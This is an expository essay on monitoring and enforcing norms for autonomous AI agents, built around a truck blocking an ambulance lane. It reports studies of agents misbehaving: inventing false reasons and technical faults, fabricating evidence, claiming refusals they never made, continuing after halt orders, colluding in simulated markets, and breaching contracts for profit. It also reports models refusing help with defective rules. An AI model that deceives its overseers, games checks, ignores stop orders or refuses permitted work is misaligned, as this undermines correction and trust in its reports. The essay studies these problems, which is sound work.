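| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| ObligationGuard | 83 | 58 | 22 | 86 | 89 |

No existing model found even half of the obligations, and the best produced a complete and correct list in only 12 of 120 runs. The existing guard models did worse than most of the general-purpose ones, probably because their developers had trained them to recognise forbidden actions. Llama Guard reported nothing in any run.

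Detection was harder when more actions followed the earliest obligation and when a run had more obligations. Five of the stronger models found 43% of the obligations on average when at most four actions followed the earliest one, and 25% when more than sixteen did. The number of obligations mattered even more. The same models found 58% when a run had one obligation and 24% when it had five, although only nine runs had five. Precision fell much less as the number of later actions grew, so the models were mostly overlooking obligations rather than inventing them.

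GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the benchmark, wrote the training data for ObligationGuard and judged whether answers matched. It was also one of the models tested. This may favour models that use similar criteria for what counts as an obligation. The engineers' corrections reduce the problem, and a human check of 400 of its matching decisions agreed with 95% of them.

A monitor can also help prevent a breach if it reports while the agent can still act. In a further experiment with 186 coding tasks, Feng and colleagues waited until the agent first tried to stop, then gave it ObligationGuard's list and let it continue. The list raised the number of solutions that were both working and secure from 12 to 28. A general reminder to recheck safety raised it only to 15.

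These scores are more relevant to institutions that expect an agent to do whatever safety requires and rely on another model to detect when it doesn't. They do not apply directly to the junction, where the exact orders are available to the controller.

### From an event to a decision

Once an institution has found a possible breach, it needs a procedure for handling it. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, whose test for weighing an agent's options appeared earlier, also designed a pipeline for the institution. It keeps two things apart: the norms, $N$, which determine what agents must do and what counts as a breach, and the enforcement policy, $P$, which determines the penalties and the reasons that can reduce or cancel them. It handles each event as follows:

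1. The institution opens a case. The case identifies the agent, the act, the time and the circumstances, and contains the evidence, an account of what happened and any reason the agent offers.
2. It works out which obligations applied. From the norms $N$ and the relevant facts $C_e$ it obtains a set $I_e$, after resolving conflicts between norms.
3. It looks for a breach. The set $B_e$ contains those members of $I_e$ that the agent violated. If $B_e$ is empty, the institution closes the case as compliant.
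4. It resolves missing or inconsistent information, a step called triage. This can include finding out what the agent's reason was. If the facts change, the institution repeats steps 2 and 3, and it records why it amended the case.
5. It checks the reason. At a minimum, the reason must be relevant to the breach and consistent with the account, and no reliable evidence may contradict it.
6. It decides whether to waive the penalty.
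7. If there is no waiver, it assigns the breach to one class and applies the response for that class.

Step 6 depends on four conditions, all of which must hold:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{WaiveJust}(P,e,B_e) \equiv\ & B_e \neq \varnothing \\
\wedge\ & \text{reason}(e) = \text{justification} \\
\wedge\ & \text{JustificationValidated}(e) \\
\wedge\ & \text{WaiverPermitted}(P,e,B_e)
\end{aligned}
$$

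Here $e$ is the event. A waiver requires that a breach occurred, the agent offered a justification, the justification passes the check in step 5, and the policy permits a waiver in the circumstances. A true justification may therefore not be enough. If the policy permits waivers only for danger to people, a truck that stayed put to avoid scraping a parked car gets no waiver, however good its footage. The formula leaves the decision about acceptable reasons to the policy, whose content Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues don't specify.

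The pipeline has five classes of breach:

| Class | When it applies | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Exception | All four waiver conditions hold | Record the breach and waive or reduce the penalty |
| Unintentional | The agent has an excuse that passes the check | Respond in proportion, often more lightly, and improve information, training or interfaces |
| Civil disobedience | The agent publicly declares its breach, explains it as a protest against the norm and accepts a penalty | Penalise, and record the protest for a review of the norm |
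| Trolling | The agent publicly declares its breach, gives no reason, and acts provocatively to attract a penalty | Penalise, and exclude the case from any review of the norm |
| Direct | Any other breach | Penalise, and check whether monitoring needs to improve |

In the example of civil disobedience, a social media platform bans images of female nipples. Activists openly post such images to promote breast self-examination and breastfeeding, and accept being banned for it. The example of trolling is a driverless car that always breaks the speed limit because its owner wants everyone to know he can afford the fines. The activists and the car's owner both want an audience, and the pipeline penalises both breaches, but only the activists' case reaches the people who can change the rule.

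The boundary between trolling and civil disobedience seems easy to cross. A breach counts as trolling only if the agent gives no reason, so the owner of the speeding car could say he was protesting against speed limits and pay his fines without complaint. He would then meet the conditions for civil disobedience unless the institution rejected his explanation. The minimal test in step 5 was hardly designed to check whether a protest is sincere, which is quite different from checking whether there was a cyclist in the road.

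### Why a waived breach stays on the record

An institution could avoid waivers by writing exceptions into the norms, as in the Dutch traffic article that Prakken described. It would then close the cyclist's case as compliant at step 3.

Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues prefer to leave the norm unchanged and put the waiver in the policy, because this keeps breaches visible. If trucks at one junction refuse to move because of cyclists fifty times in a month, an exception in the norm would have every refusal recorded as compliance. With the exception in the policy, they are recorded as fifty waived breaches, and someone may ask why the cycle lane runs so close to the lane that ambulances need. Keeping the two separate also means that a waiver for one truck does not loosen the order for the next, and that the institution can change its fines without rewriting its traffic rules.

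The disadvantage is that a truck can have many breaches on its record from doing the right thing. Anyone who counts breaches without reading the waivers, such as an insurer or another institution, would mistake the most careful truck for the least reliable.

### The truck's four causes

The pipeline starts from an event, and a truck that stands still doesn't produce one. A timer has to supply it: thirty seconds have passed and the lane is still occupied. The designers guarantee that every observed event becomes a case, but an omission that nobody was timing is not an observed event, so the guarantee does not cover it. With the timer in place, the four causes lead to these outcomes:

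- **The lost message.** The controller finds a breach and no reason, since the truck does not know that it has anything to explain. During triage the controller asks the truck and finds no acknowledgement in the radio log. The truck has a valid excuse, so the breach is unintentional. The truck gets a lighter response, and an engineer looks at the radio.
- **The stalled van.** The truck reports that the van is blocking its way out, and the camera confirms it. The breach is again unintentional.
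- **The cyclist.** The truck says that moving would have hit her. If this passes the check and the policy permits waivers for danger to people, the breach is an exception and the truck pays nothing, or at least less.
- **The delivery slot.** An honest truck can offer only an explanation, and it is not protesting against the order, so the breach is direct and the truck pays the penalty.

This is a clear improvement on fining every truck or none. However, the waiver formula accepts only justifications, so the truck that could not move from behind the van gets a response that is "often mitigated", while one that chose not to move may escape any penalty. An agent that could not have complied seems to deserve a penalty even less than one that refused. An institution can correct this by setting the penalty for excused breaches at zero, but the pipeline does not require it to.

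### A true reason that fails the check

The "direct" class is described as deliberate rule-breaking, but the pipeline also uses it for any breach that fits no other class. An agent with a true reason that it cannot prove may therefore be put in the same class as the truck that was protecting its delivery slot.

How often this would happen depends on the check in step 5. Under the minimal test, a reason can pass without evidence as long as nothing reliable contradicts it. The truck beside the cyclist might get its waiver without providing evidence. So might the truck with the delivery slot, if it falsely claimed there was a cyclist and the controller's camera did not cover that side. A stricter institution would demand footage and reject the false claim, but it would also fine a truck that really was beside a cyclist if its camera had failed.

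Even the minimal test can reject a true reason. Suppose the truck itself hides the cyclist from the controller's camera. The camera shows an empty road, and the institution regards the camera as reliable, so the evidence appears to contradict the truck's reason. The waiver fails and, because the truck has offered no excuse or protest, the breach counts as direct. The institution then penalises the truck for noticing what the camera missed, even though that ability was a main reason for letting it refuse.

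An agent that cannot express its reason has a similar problem, because if triage fails to establish a reason, the case is tagged "unknown" and none of the rules for the milder classes can apply. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues allow an institution to reclassify a case when new evidence arrives, as long as it records the change, but they do not specify whether it would refund the penalty.

A class called "unresolved" would be more accurate. The institution could hold back the penalty while it looked for evidence, and it would no longer count breaches with unproven reasons as deliberate in its statistics. But an agent in a hurry would gain from this class if cases stayed in it for long, so the institution would still need a good way to check the reasons agents give.

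### An institution that makes mistakes

Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they implicitly assume the institution is infallible, and they leave the right to contest its decisions to future work. They ran no experiment because they thought a toy system in a narrow domain would reveal no more about the design's weaknesses than conceptual analysis would.

This is doubtful, because some of the weaknesses follow from arithmetic. Suppose an institution used Claude Opus 4.8 to find omissions and the model performed as it did on ObligationBench, flagging 93% of the unfinished runs and wrongly flagging 21% of the finished ones. If 100 out of 1,000 runs had something outstanding, it would flag about 93 of those and about 188 of the other 900. Two thirds of the flagged runs would then be false alarms, even if the rest of the pipeline sorted every case perfectly. The figure of 100 is invented,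 and the benchmark's finished runs were chosen to be difficult, so ordinary work might cause fewer false alarms.

The pipeline also gives an agent accused by mistake little way to defend itself. The agent did what it was supposed to do, so it has nothing to justify or excuse, and the available tags for a reason (justification, explanation, excuse, none and unknown) don't include denial. Its best chance of being cleared is triage, which can correct the facts and lead to a new search that finds no breach. But triage starts only if information is missing or inconsistent, so an institution that sees no inconsistency between its own evidence and account might never start it.

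Agents may also deliberately mislead the institution. Ye and Steinhardt (*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, 2026) found in simulations that false reports by misbehaving language-model agents led a simple enforcement mechanism to remove compliant agents almost as fast as violators in two of three settings.

### The ambulance is still waiting

The pipeline's possible outcomes are a penalty, a waiver, an audit or a note for reformers, all of which concern the agent or the rules. The pipeline has no step for the unfinished task, so a case can close as "breached, waived" while the left lane is still blocked.

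Sorting breaches also takes time. The controller may need to question the truck, find the radio log and compare two cameras before it knows whether the truck has an excuse or is lying. The ambulance cannot wait, so the search for another route has to begin at second 30.

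## Checking a claimed safety reason

Once truck owners know that a truck can avoid the fine by reporting a cyclist, a truck that is only protecting its delivery slot gains by reporting one too, even if no cyclist is there. The institution grants a waiver only if the reason passes a check, so errors in the check can excuse false reports or penalize true ones.

### Inventing a better reason

Language-model agents sometimes mislead others about their reasons without being told to. Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Trilemma*, simulated a company in which personal agents divide up work on behalf of their employees. Two employees, Alice and Carol, privately refuse to work with Bob because of past harassment, but one of them must work with him. Their agents may not reveal what an employee said in private, and the agent chairing the discussion keeps asking for "the actual obstacle".

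Of the 140 agents running on open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), 135 tried to keep their employee away from Bob, and 107 of those misled the others. Forty-one made false claims, for instance that Alice was well prepared for the other task. The other 66 gave a true fact as their reason when it was not the real one. Most of the 41 false claims began with a fact, such as a past project, and drew a conclusion that contradicted other evidence the agent had read. Only 8 were made up entirely. About three in ten agents made false claims whether or not they were told never to lie on Alice's behalf. These rates come from a single, unusually sympathetic scenario, so they may not carry over to trucks.

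In a variant of the experiment, a colleague called George asks to meet Alice at four o'clock, and Bob then proposes the same time for the meeting that Alice wants to avoid. In 8 of 10 runs, Alice's agent, using GPT-5.6 Sol, described George's meeting as a fixed commitment. When Alice had no objection to Bob, her agent usually asked George to move. George's request was genuine, so a check of the messages would have supported the excuse. The excuse became apparent only by comparison with agents that had no motive to avoid Bob's meeting.

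*Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) reports cruder inventions. The researchers had GPT-4o play bank staff who could not fulfil a customer's request, and closed off its honest answers one by one. While honest answers remained, it invented no system failures in 360 turns of conversation. With most of them closed, it made up technical faults, such as a delayed hand-off between two systems, in 6 of 8 long sessions. GPT-4o is an old model and the prompts were extreme, but designers can still learn from the result. A truck that can only reply "done" or "unsafe" has to lie or stay silent if it has any other reason for declining. The available replies should also include "I am declining, and safety is not the reason".

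An institution may not catch a lie by reading the agent's written reasoning, because the reasoning might look sincere by the time the agent posts its message. In 20 of the 41 false claims in the company experiment, the agent first acknowledged in its reasoning that the claim was false. But in 18 of these it then argued the doubt away, and in 12 it ended up treating the claim as true.

An agent that controls its own records can also fabricate evidence. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) reports tests of 11 agents in environments where researchers had introduced faults. Agents hid failures and claimed to have done things they had not, and several models created a file and passed it off as a download. These models are now old, but the problem does not depend on the model, because a truck gains if the institution believes its account. Even a truck that reports honestly may have mistaken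 a signpost for a cyclist, and repeating its account would not reveal the mistake.

### Records that the agent did not write

A claim has to be specific before anyone can check it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proposes fixing four things before reading any evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period in question, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict of "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable".

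In an invented example, a firm says that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. The agent's log shows that a user confirmed one such email in a chat window. The mail gateway's log shows that the email went out, but the approval server's log has no approval for it. The email would look approved to someone who read only the agent's log, but the other two logs contradict the firm's claim if the approval log is complete.

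For the truck, "moving was unsafe" is too vague to check, but "a cyclist was within a metre of my right side from second 4 to second 30" can be checked against several kinds of evidence.

The truck's sensor record is the most direct evidence, but the truck wrote it. A digital signature can show that nobody has altered the file since it was signed, but as *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) cautions, signing a record does not establish that its content is true. For example, the truck could sign footage of a cyclist from the day before. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) counts a receipt as evidence only if it is tied to the specific operation it reports on. At the junction, a recorder that the driving software cannot write to could stamp each frame with the time and the number of the order.

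The same paper has two rules that would protect honest trucks. First, a missing record does not count as evidence that nothing was there, so a gap in the footage does not prove that the road was clear. Second, records that contradict one another count as a failed measurement, not as a finding against anyone. The second rule would have prevented the controller from treating its own view as decisive in the earlier case where the truck hid the cyclist from the controller's camera.

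Other vehicles, a shop camera or the cyclist's phone may provide evidence, but whoever supplies it can have an interest in the outcome. Two trucks from one fleet share an owner and probably the same detection software, so their agreement adds little. The check must also cover why the truck acted as it did. In their simulations, Ye and Steinhardt had a language model check reports made against an agent by reading the agent's recent actions, the norms and the reporter's reason. The prompt told the model not to make assumptions about the broader context. A model following that instruction can establish that a truck stayed in the lane but not why, because the cyclist is part of the broader context.

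The time at which the truck first reported the danger also matters. If it reports a cyclist at second 5, the controller can turn a camera towards her while she is still there, and the truck can't yet fit its claim to the other evidence. If it reports her at second 31, it has had time to see what the cameras missed. But an honest truck may report late because it was busy avoiding an accident, and an early report may be a lie prepared in advance. The institution should therefore consider timing when deciding how much other evidence to demand, but timing alone should not settle the case.

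Finally, the institution can look at what other agents did in the same position. Suppose late trucks report cyclists after 12% of orders, and trucks with time to spare do so after 3%. The difference is a good reason to audit the late trucks, but it doesn't prove that any particular report was false.

A closer comparison would follow the experiment with George's meeting. An inspector could replay the truck's recorded sensor data through the truck's software with the delivery deadline removed. If the truck now moves, the deadline was probably what kept it in the lane, even if there really was a cyclist. This would address Singh and Singh's question about whether the agent acted on the reason it gives. The inspector would need access to the software, which the owner may refuse, and the software would have to behave consistently enough for one replay to be reliable evidence.

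### Counting the errors

Suppose an institution receives 1,000 refusals that cite safety, and its check accepts 90% of true reasons and 10% of false ones. All the figures in this part are illustrative. The results depend heavily on how many of the refusals are justified:

| Justified refusals | Deserved waivers | Undeserved waivers | Justified agents penalised |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | 270 | 70 | 30 |
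| 50 | 45 | 95 | 5 |

With 300 justified refusals, the institution grants 340 waivers, and about a fifth of them are undeserved. With only 50, it grants 140 waivers, and 95 of them, about two thirds, are undeserved. The undeserved share rises because many more of the claimed reasons are false, even though the check is just as accurate.

If $p$ is the share of refusals that are justified, $t$ the share of true reasons that the check accepts and $f$ the share of false ones, the undeserved share of waivers is

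$$\frac{(1-p)f}{pt+(1-p)f}$$

The check would have to accept only about 1.2% of false reasons, instead of 10%, to bring the undeserved share in the second row back down to a fifth.

The share of justified refusals is also unlikely to stay the same once agents learn that a safety reason can bring a waiver. If the number of justified refusals stayed at 300 but unjustified ones rose from 700 to 2,700, the institution would grant 270 deserved waivers and 270 undeserved ones. An institution that measured its check in a trial, before agents had adapted to it, would probably be too optimistic. (The same errors limit what a fine can achieve, since some cheats escape it and some honest agents pay it.)

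Independent evidence greatly reduces the number of undeserved waivers. Suppose the institution adds a second check with the same error rates, whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, and grants a waiver only if both accept the reason. Together they accept 81% of true reasons and 1% of false ones. With 300 justified refusals, undeserved waivers fall from 70 to 7. But if the institution penalises every agent without a waiver, it penalises 57 justified agents instead of 30.

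The institution can avoid this by penalising an agent only when both checks reject its reason. It then penalises 3 justified agents and still grants only 7 undeserved waivers. Somebody has to examine the 180 cases in which the checks disagree, 126 of which involve false reasons. The improvement also depends on the checks making unrelated mistakes, which isn't true of two cameras on the same pole, because both will miss the cyclist in fog.

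### How many refusals are justified

Nobody seems to have measured what share of autonomous agents' refusals are justified. That share depends on how often agents refuse when they should and how often they breach obligations because it suits them. Four experiments from 2026 give some idea of both rates, although three of them used models older than the current frontier.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The tasks in each pair differed in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and hold back in the other. In one task, an agent had to write a briefing on the approved 2024 draft of a policy, but a registry listed the 2025 version as approved. To pass, an agent that held back also had to refuse openly or ask for clarification.

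On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks that called for action and 59.1% of those that called for restraint. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, getting both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did almost as well. When the warning sign emerged during the work, the agent had seen it and continued in 74% of the failures. An institution that relies on agents to refuse dangerous orders should therefore expect many of them to obey. The models ranged from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5, so newer ones may do better, but in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families, later models became better at acting and worse at holding back.

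Two kinds of failure would also complicate the institution's check. In 17.8% of the runs that called for restraint, the agent neither took the action nor clearly refused. At the junction, this would look like a breach without a reason, so the institution might fine a truck that was right to stop. In another 2.6%, the agent took the action and then claimed to have refused, which a log of its actions would reveal.

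Sometimes an agent can point to a written notice. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) gave agents the harmless task of checking a server's disk space and had the server display a message asking automated agents to withdraw. Across four models with 20 attempts each, the agents stopped 82.5% of the time. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always stopped, GPT-4o stopped in 75% of attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 55%.

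In a smaller experiment, some agents also had instructions saying that the owner had authorised the check. GPT-4o then went ahead in 4 of 5 attempts, while GPT-4o-mini still stopped in all 5 and the coding agent Claude Code stopped in both of its attempts. The samples are tiny and the models old. It is also unclear which agents were right, since an owner may well authorise something that a general notice forbids. Still, this is one of the easiest reasons for an institution to verify, because the message carries an identification number. If the agent cites that number, the institution can match it against the server's records.

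An agent can notice a reason to stop and still continue. When Munirathinam sent GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini an order to halt in the middle of a task, both models continued to the end in all 40 attempts, including 20 in which the agent mentioned the order. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 attempts. A separate program that cut off the agent's tools as soon as the order appeared worked in all 120 trials, as its design guaranteed.

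An agent also has to recognise when a rule has lost its force. In *Blind Refusal* (2026), Pattison, Manuali and Lazar put 1,290 invented cases to 18 model configurations. In most, a user wanted help getting round a rule that was unjust, absurd, unfairly applied, imposed by an illegitimate authority, or open to a justified exception. The models declined to help in 75.4% of these cases, although they considered the problem with the rule in 57.5%. When the rule was sound, they helped in only 4.2% of cases.

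The models therefore distinguished good rules from bad ones to some extent, but usually sided with the rule. They helped least often, in 22.7% of cases, when an exception was justified, and these cases most resemble the truck beside the cyclist. Helping more often did not mean judging better. Grok 4 helped with 58% of the defective rules but also with a third of the sound ones. The models, which also included GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, are no longer current, and they were advising someone else rather than deciding whether to obey an order themselves. Still, an institution that uses a language model to judge safety reasons should test the model for the same bias towards the rule.

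The fourth experiment tests breaches for profit in more recent models, though no longer the newest. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol carry out catering contracts lasting 11 simulated weeks. Each model played the customer or the supplier against a program that kept its side of the contract as long as the model did. The models broke the contract first in 16 to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 90% of its games as the customer, typically by withholding the last payment after receiving all the goods. The models did not breach less often when contracts were easier to fulfil.

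A preliminary analysis, assisted by a language model, classed 93.6% of the customers' breaches as deliberate but only 55.6% of the suppliers'. Suppliers faced changing prices, spoiled ingredients and lost deliveries, and only they could see their stock. Even a program designed to comply broke the contract as a supplier in 2.8% of games. A customer who receives too few meals therefore cannot tell bad luck from cheating, which is much the same problem the controller has with the truck.

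The models were instructed to maximise their own gain, so the rates are weak evidence about agents with other instructions. Telling the models not to break the contract first, or describing institutional incentives to keep it, lowered the rates to between 2.8 and 13.1%. The experiment also allowed no messages after signing, so it did not test whether a supplier would blame spoiled ingredients for a breach it had chosen. If agents like these learned that such a claim brings a waiver, their refusals might resemble the example with 50 justified cases more than the one with 300.

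### Appeals

Any check will reject some true reasons, so a penalised agent or its owner needs a way to contest the decision. Researchers have proposed parts of an appeals process, but no one appears to have published a test of a complete one for software agents.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends naming arbitrators, standards of evidence and cancellation periods in advance for high-value agreements, but acknowledges that this works only at human speed. *Agent TCP/IP* (2025), a proposal for transactions between agents, uses the parties' recorded negotiations as evidence and lets a third-party arbitrator make a binding decision, with the courts available if that fails. Neither process could decide within the truck's 30 seconds whether it should move, though an appeal could later return a fine or correct a record.

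Whoever hears the appeal should not depend on the same evidence and software as the original check. Suppose all 660 penalised agents in the first row of the table appeal. Only 30 of them have a true reason. If the appeal body is no more accurate than the first check, it clears 27 of those 30 and also 63 of the other 630, even if the two bodies' mistakes are unrelated. Most successful appeals would then be undeserved. An appeal should therefore require new evidence, such as a witness or a replay of the sensor data. The institution could also charge a deposit, refundable if the appeal succeeds. This would discourage hopeless appeals, but it would also deter owners who have a true reason and little money.

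The burden of proof decides who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Placing it entirely on the truck would mean fining trucks with truthful claims but broken cameras, while placing it entirely on the institution would excuse any truck with a gap in its footage. A fairer rule would require the truck to make a prompt, specific claim, and then count missing evidence against whoever was responsible for keeping it. That would be the truck if its own recorder had failed, and the institution if the junction camera had lost the footage. A truck could not then gain by switching off its recorder, although one with a truthful claim and a broken recorder might still lose.

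The institution also has to decide whether to impose the penalty while it checks the claim. Imposing it immediately harms a justified agent before its case is heard, but waiting lets an agent that lied benefit from any delay. If the penalty is a fine, a neutral party can hold the money and pay it to whoever wins. Exclusion from the junction can't be undone in the same way, because a truck that is later found justified has already lost deliveries.

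*Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for agents that maintain a shared body of knowledge, would quarantine an agent with a suspected software fault before considering punishment. It also rejects indefinite quarantine, because persistently broken agents would use up reviewers' time. A truck that keeps reporting cyclists who aren't there might have to stay away from the ambulance route until its owner has tested the sensors. This restriction protects ambulances whether the false reports are deliberate or caused by a fault, so the institution can impose it before it knows which. The restriction should still end on a fixed date unless someone finds evidence to extend it, because a long quarantine harms the truck's owner as much as a penalty would.

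## Penalties: what they deter and what they discourage

Any check of a truck's safety reasons for ignoring the junction controller will sometimes be wrong, so some trucks that cheat will escape the fine and some that refuse honestly will be fined. Raising the fine discourages both cheating and honest refusal.

### When a penalty is large enough

The standard analysis comes from the economist Gary Becker, who in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) treated an offender as someone who compares what an offence would gain with what it might cost. Suppose a truck gains $G$ by staying in its lane, and the institution penalises it with probability $p$. If the penalty is $F$, staying costs the truck $pF$ on average, so it gains nothing overall if

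$$pF \ge G$$

If keeping the delivery slot is worth 9 units to the truck and the institution penalises half of such breaches, the fine must be at least 18. If it penalises only a tenth, the fine must be at least 90. An institution can therefore make up for weak monitoring with large fines. This is tempting because, as Becker saw, catching offenders uses up resources, whereas a fine only moves money from one party to another.

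The condition assumes that the truck knows $p$ and $F$ and judges a fine only by its expected value, $pF$. It also leaves out the truck's reason for staying, so a large enough fine can deter the truck from staying to protect a cyclist as well as from staying to keep a delivery slot. The institution should not just choose an enormous fine, because agents that aren't cheating sometimes have to pay it.

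### A test in a simulated market

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) applied the deterrence condition to language models that ran competing firms. The setup was a form of Cournot competition. Two firms each made two products and decided every round how much of each to make, and a product's price fell as the total quantity rose. Lin and colleagues (2024) had found that language models in this position tend to divide the market, even when they cannot talk to each other. Each firm makes mostly one product and leaves the other to its rival, so neither has much competition.

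The new experiment compared three regimes. In the ungoverned regime, each firm was prompted to maximise its long-run profit. The "constitutional" regime added a written notice to the prompt, prohibiting collusion, market division and restricting output. The notice mentioned possible monitoring, but nothing happened to a firm that ignored it.

The institutional regime added enforcement. One program looked for signs of collusion in the published quantities and market shares, and another imposed penalties according to rules fixed in advance. Neither program changed what a firm decided to produce. The penalties formed a ladder:

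1. A warning is a public notice and costs the firm nothing.
2. A fine takes 35% of the round's profit, rising to 75% and then 100% for repeated violations, with a minimum of $200.
3. A suspension stops the firm from producing anything for a fixed period, such as five rounds.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are no longer current. Each model played against a copy of itself and each of the others, making six configurations. Each regime had 90 runs, 15 per configuration. The researchers gave each run a collusion tier from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), based on how far the firms specialised and how concentrated the market for each product became. The baseline was the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, the outcome in which neither firm could earn more by changing only its own quantities.

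| | Ungoverned | Written prohibition | Enforced penalties |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The institution lowered the mean tier in all six configurations. The written prohibition had no reliable effect. It lowered the tier from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini.

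Written rules may still be useful. In the catering contracts that Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues tested, an instruction not to be the first to break the contract greatly reduced breaches. Their models were newer than those in the Cournot experiment, and withholding a payment is a single, obvious act, while firms can drift into dividing a market over many rounds. That experiment's notice also told each firm to set the quantities that maximised its own profit, which may have weakened the prohibition.

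The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the fines. Under the institution, each firm received a notice in every round with its own status, its rival's status and advice to "diversify across commodities". A fourth regime with these notices and no fines would have shown how much of the improvement came from the advice. The institution penalised specialisation and concentration, which are also the two things the collusion tier measured. Total profits fell by about 16%, which fits with less collusion, but the fines may account for part of the fall. This makes it hard to tell how much the firms' customers would have gained.

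Penalties can discourage a first breach or stop an agent from continuing one. The experiment mostly shows the second effect. The institution took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. In those runs, the first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average. Correcting a firm after five rounds is still worthwhile if the market continues for many more, but at the junction, a truck has already delayed an ambulance by the time it learns from its first fine.

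The delay also affects the deterrence condition, which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues write as

$$pS \ge \Delta\pi$$

where $\Delta\pi$ is the extra profit from one round of collusion, $p$ is the chance that the evidence triggers a penalty within the monitoring period, and $S$ is the expected loss from the penalty. If the monitoring period covers several rounds, a firm can collect the extra profit several times before it pays anything. The right-hand side should then include all of those rounds.

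The experiment tested collusion, not justified refusal. No firm had a good reason to specialise, and the enforcement rules give firms no chance to offer one. If a firm made only one product because its machinery for the other had broken down, the monitoring program could wrongly flag this as market division and start the escalating penalties. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper with the same main title, describes the aim as an environment in which compliance is each agent's best response. That seems right for preventing collusion. But if an institution made compliance a truck's best response to every order, this would include orders that were dangerous to obey because a cyclist was beside the truck.

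### Returning to good standing

Restoration returns a penalised agent to good standing. In the Cournot experiment, warnings and suspensions expired after a set time. A fined firm could return to good standing through a spell of clean behaviour. It could also earn a credit for two consecutive rounds of improvement and spend it to lower its fine by one level. A firm could hold up to three credits, which decayed over ten rounds. It got no relief while the market remained too concentrated.

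A penalised agent needs a way to recover, because otherwise it gains nothing by improving. A firm that loses all its profit in every round, whatever it produces, might as well collude. However, the experiment provides little evidence about the credits. The institution granted only 30 of them in 90 runs, compared with 427 fines, and the published comparison did not include a regime with fines but no credits.

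Suspending one of the two firms in this market gives the other a monopoly, an extreme version of what the institution was trying to prevent. The rules permitted suspension only after sustained signs of coordination, and the institution rejected 244 requests for suspension because they didn't meet that condition. Banning a truck from a junction creates a similar problem if the truck is carrying something people urgently need.

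Restoration can also be too easy. If a first warning carries no fine and expires after 30 days, each truck can ignore one order a month without paying anything, and an owner with 300 trucks could ignore ten orders a day. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues list such "zero-cost cycles" among the loopholes that designers should test for. The junction could close this loophole by counting warnings against the owner instead of the truck.

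Requiring a run of obeyed orders before restoration seems better than waiting for a date, because the truck has to show the behaviour the institution wants. But suppose a truck needs ten in a row, has obeyed nine, and then finds a cyclist beside it. Refusing the next order would reset its count and might also bring a fine. A refusal that earns a waiver should therefore leave the count at nine.

A truck with a defective sensor needs a repair, and its restoration should depend on a test of the sensor. Obeying a series of orders on clear roads would not show whether the truck still mistakes signposts for cyclists.

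### Agents that plan around penalties

The Cournot firms discovered the consequences of collusion as they went along, but an agent can also add up the likely penalties before it acts. *Penalization Framework For Autonomous Agents Using Answer Set Programming* (Tummala, 2023) proposed an agent that chooses the plan with the smallest total penalty, unless it has an emergency goal such as saving a life. That paper was a research plan without results, but *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) developed the idea into a working system.

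In answer set programming, a programmer writes down facts and rules, and a program called a solver finds the combinations of statements that satisfy them all. Here, each combination describes a possible plan and the rules it would break. An agent can incur a penalty by doing something that is not permitted, by doing something it must refrain from, or by omitting something it must do. If $V_i$ is the set of rules that a plan breaks at step $i$ and $p_r$ is the penalty for breaking rule $r$, then

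$$\text{total penalty} = \sum_i \sum_{r \in V_i} p_r$$

Most penalties in the traffic example range from 1 to 3 points. In ordinary mode, the agent looks for the plan with the fewest penalty points and breaks ties by travel time. In emergency mode, it minimises travel time first and breaks ties by penalty points.

One test asks for a route between two places on a small city map. In the ordinary plan, the agent waits for a stopped school bus. This plan takes 67 units of time and incurs no points. The emergency plan takes 30 units and incurs 15 points. It includes passing a "Do not enter" sign and driving at 85 miles per hour where the limit is 25.

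Tummala and Inclezan limit what an emergency can justify. They suggest a penalty of 50 points for breaking the rules about pedestrians and stopped school buses, and add a constraint that excludes any plan containing such a penalty. In another emergency test, the agent drives at 85 miles per hour, stops for people crossing the road, and then continues at 45. An earlier system, which looked only for the plan with the fewest steps, did not stop. When every plan would harm someone, they suggest replacing the constraint with an instruction to minimise the harm.

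A truck with a ban of this kind would stay put beside the cyclist however large the fine was, because the solver would discard any plan that hit her. The truck would still incur points for ignoring the order, so its owner would be penalized for the correct decision unless the institution granted a waiver. The ban is a better safeguard than a carefully chosen fine, but the junction controller cannot assume that every truck has one, since the trucks come from different companies.

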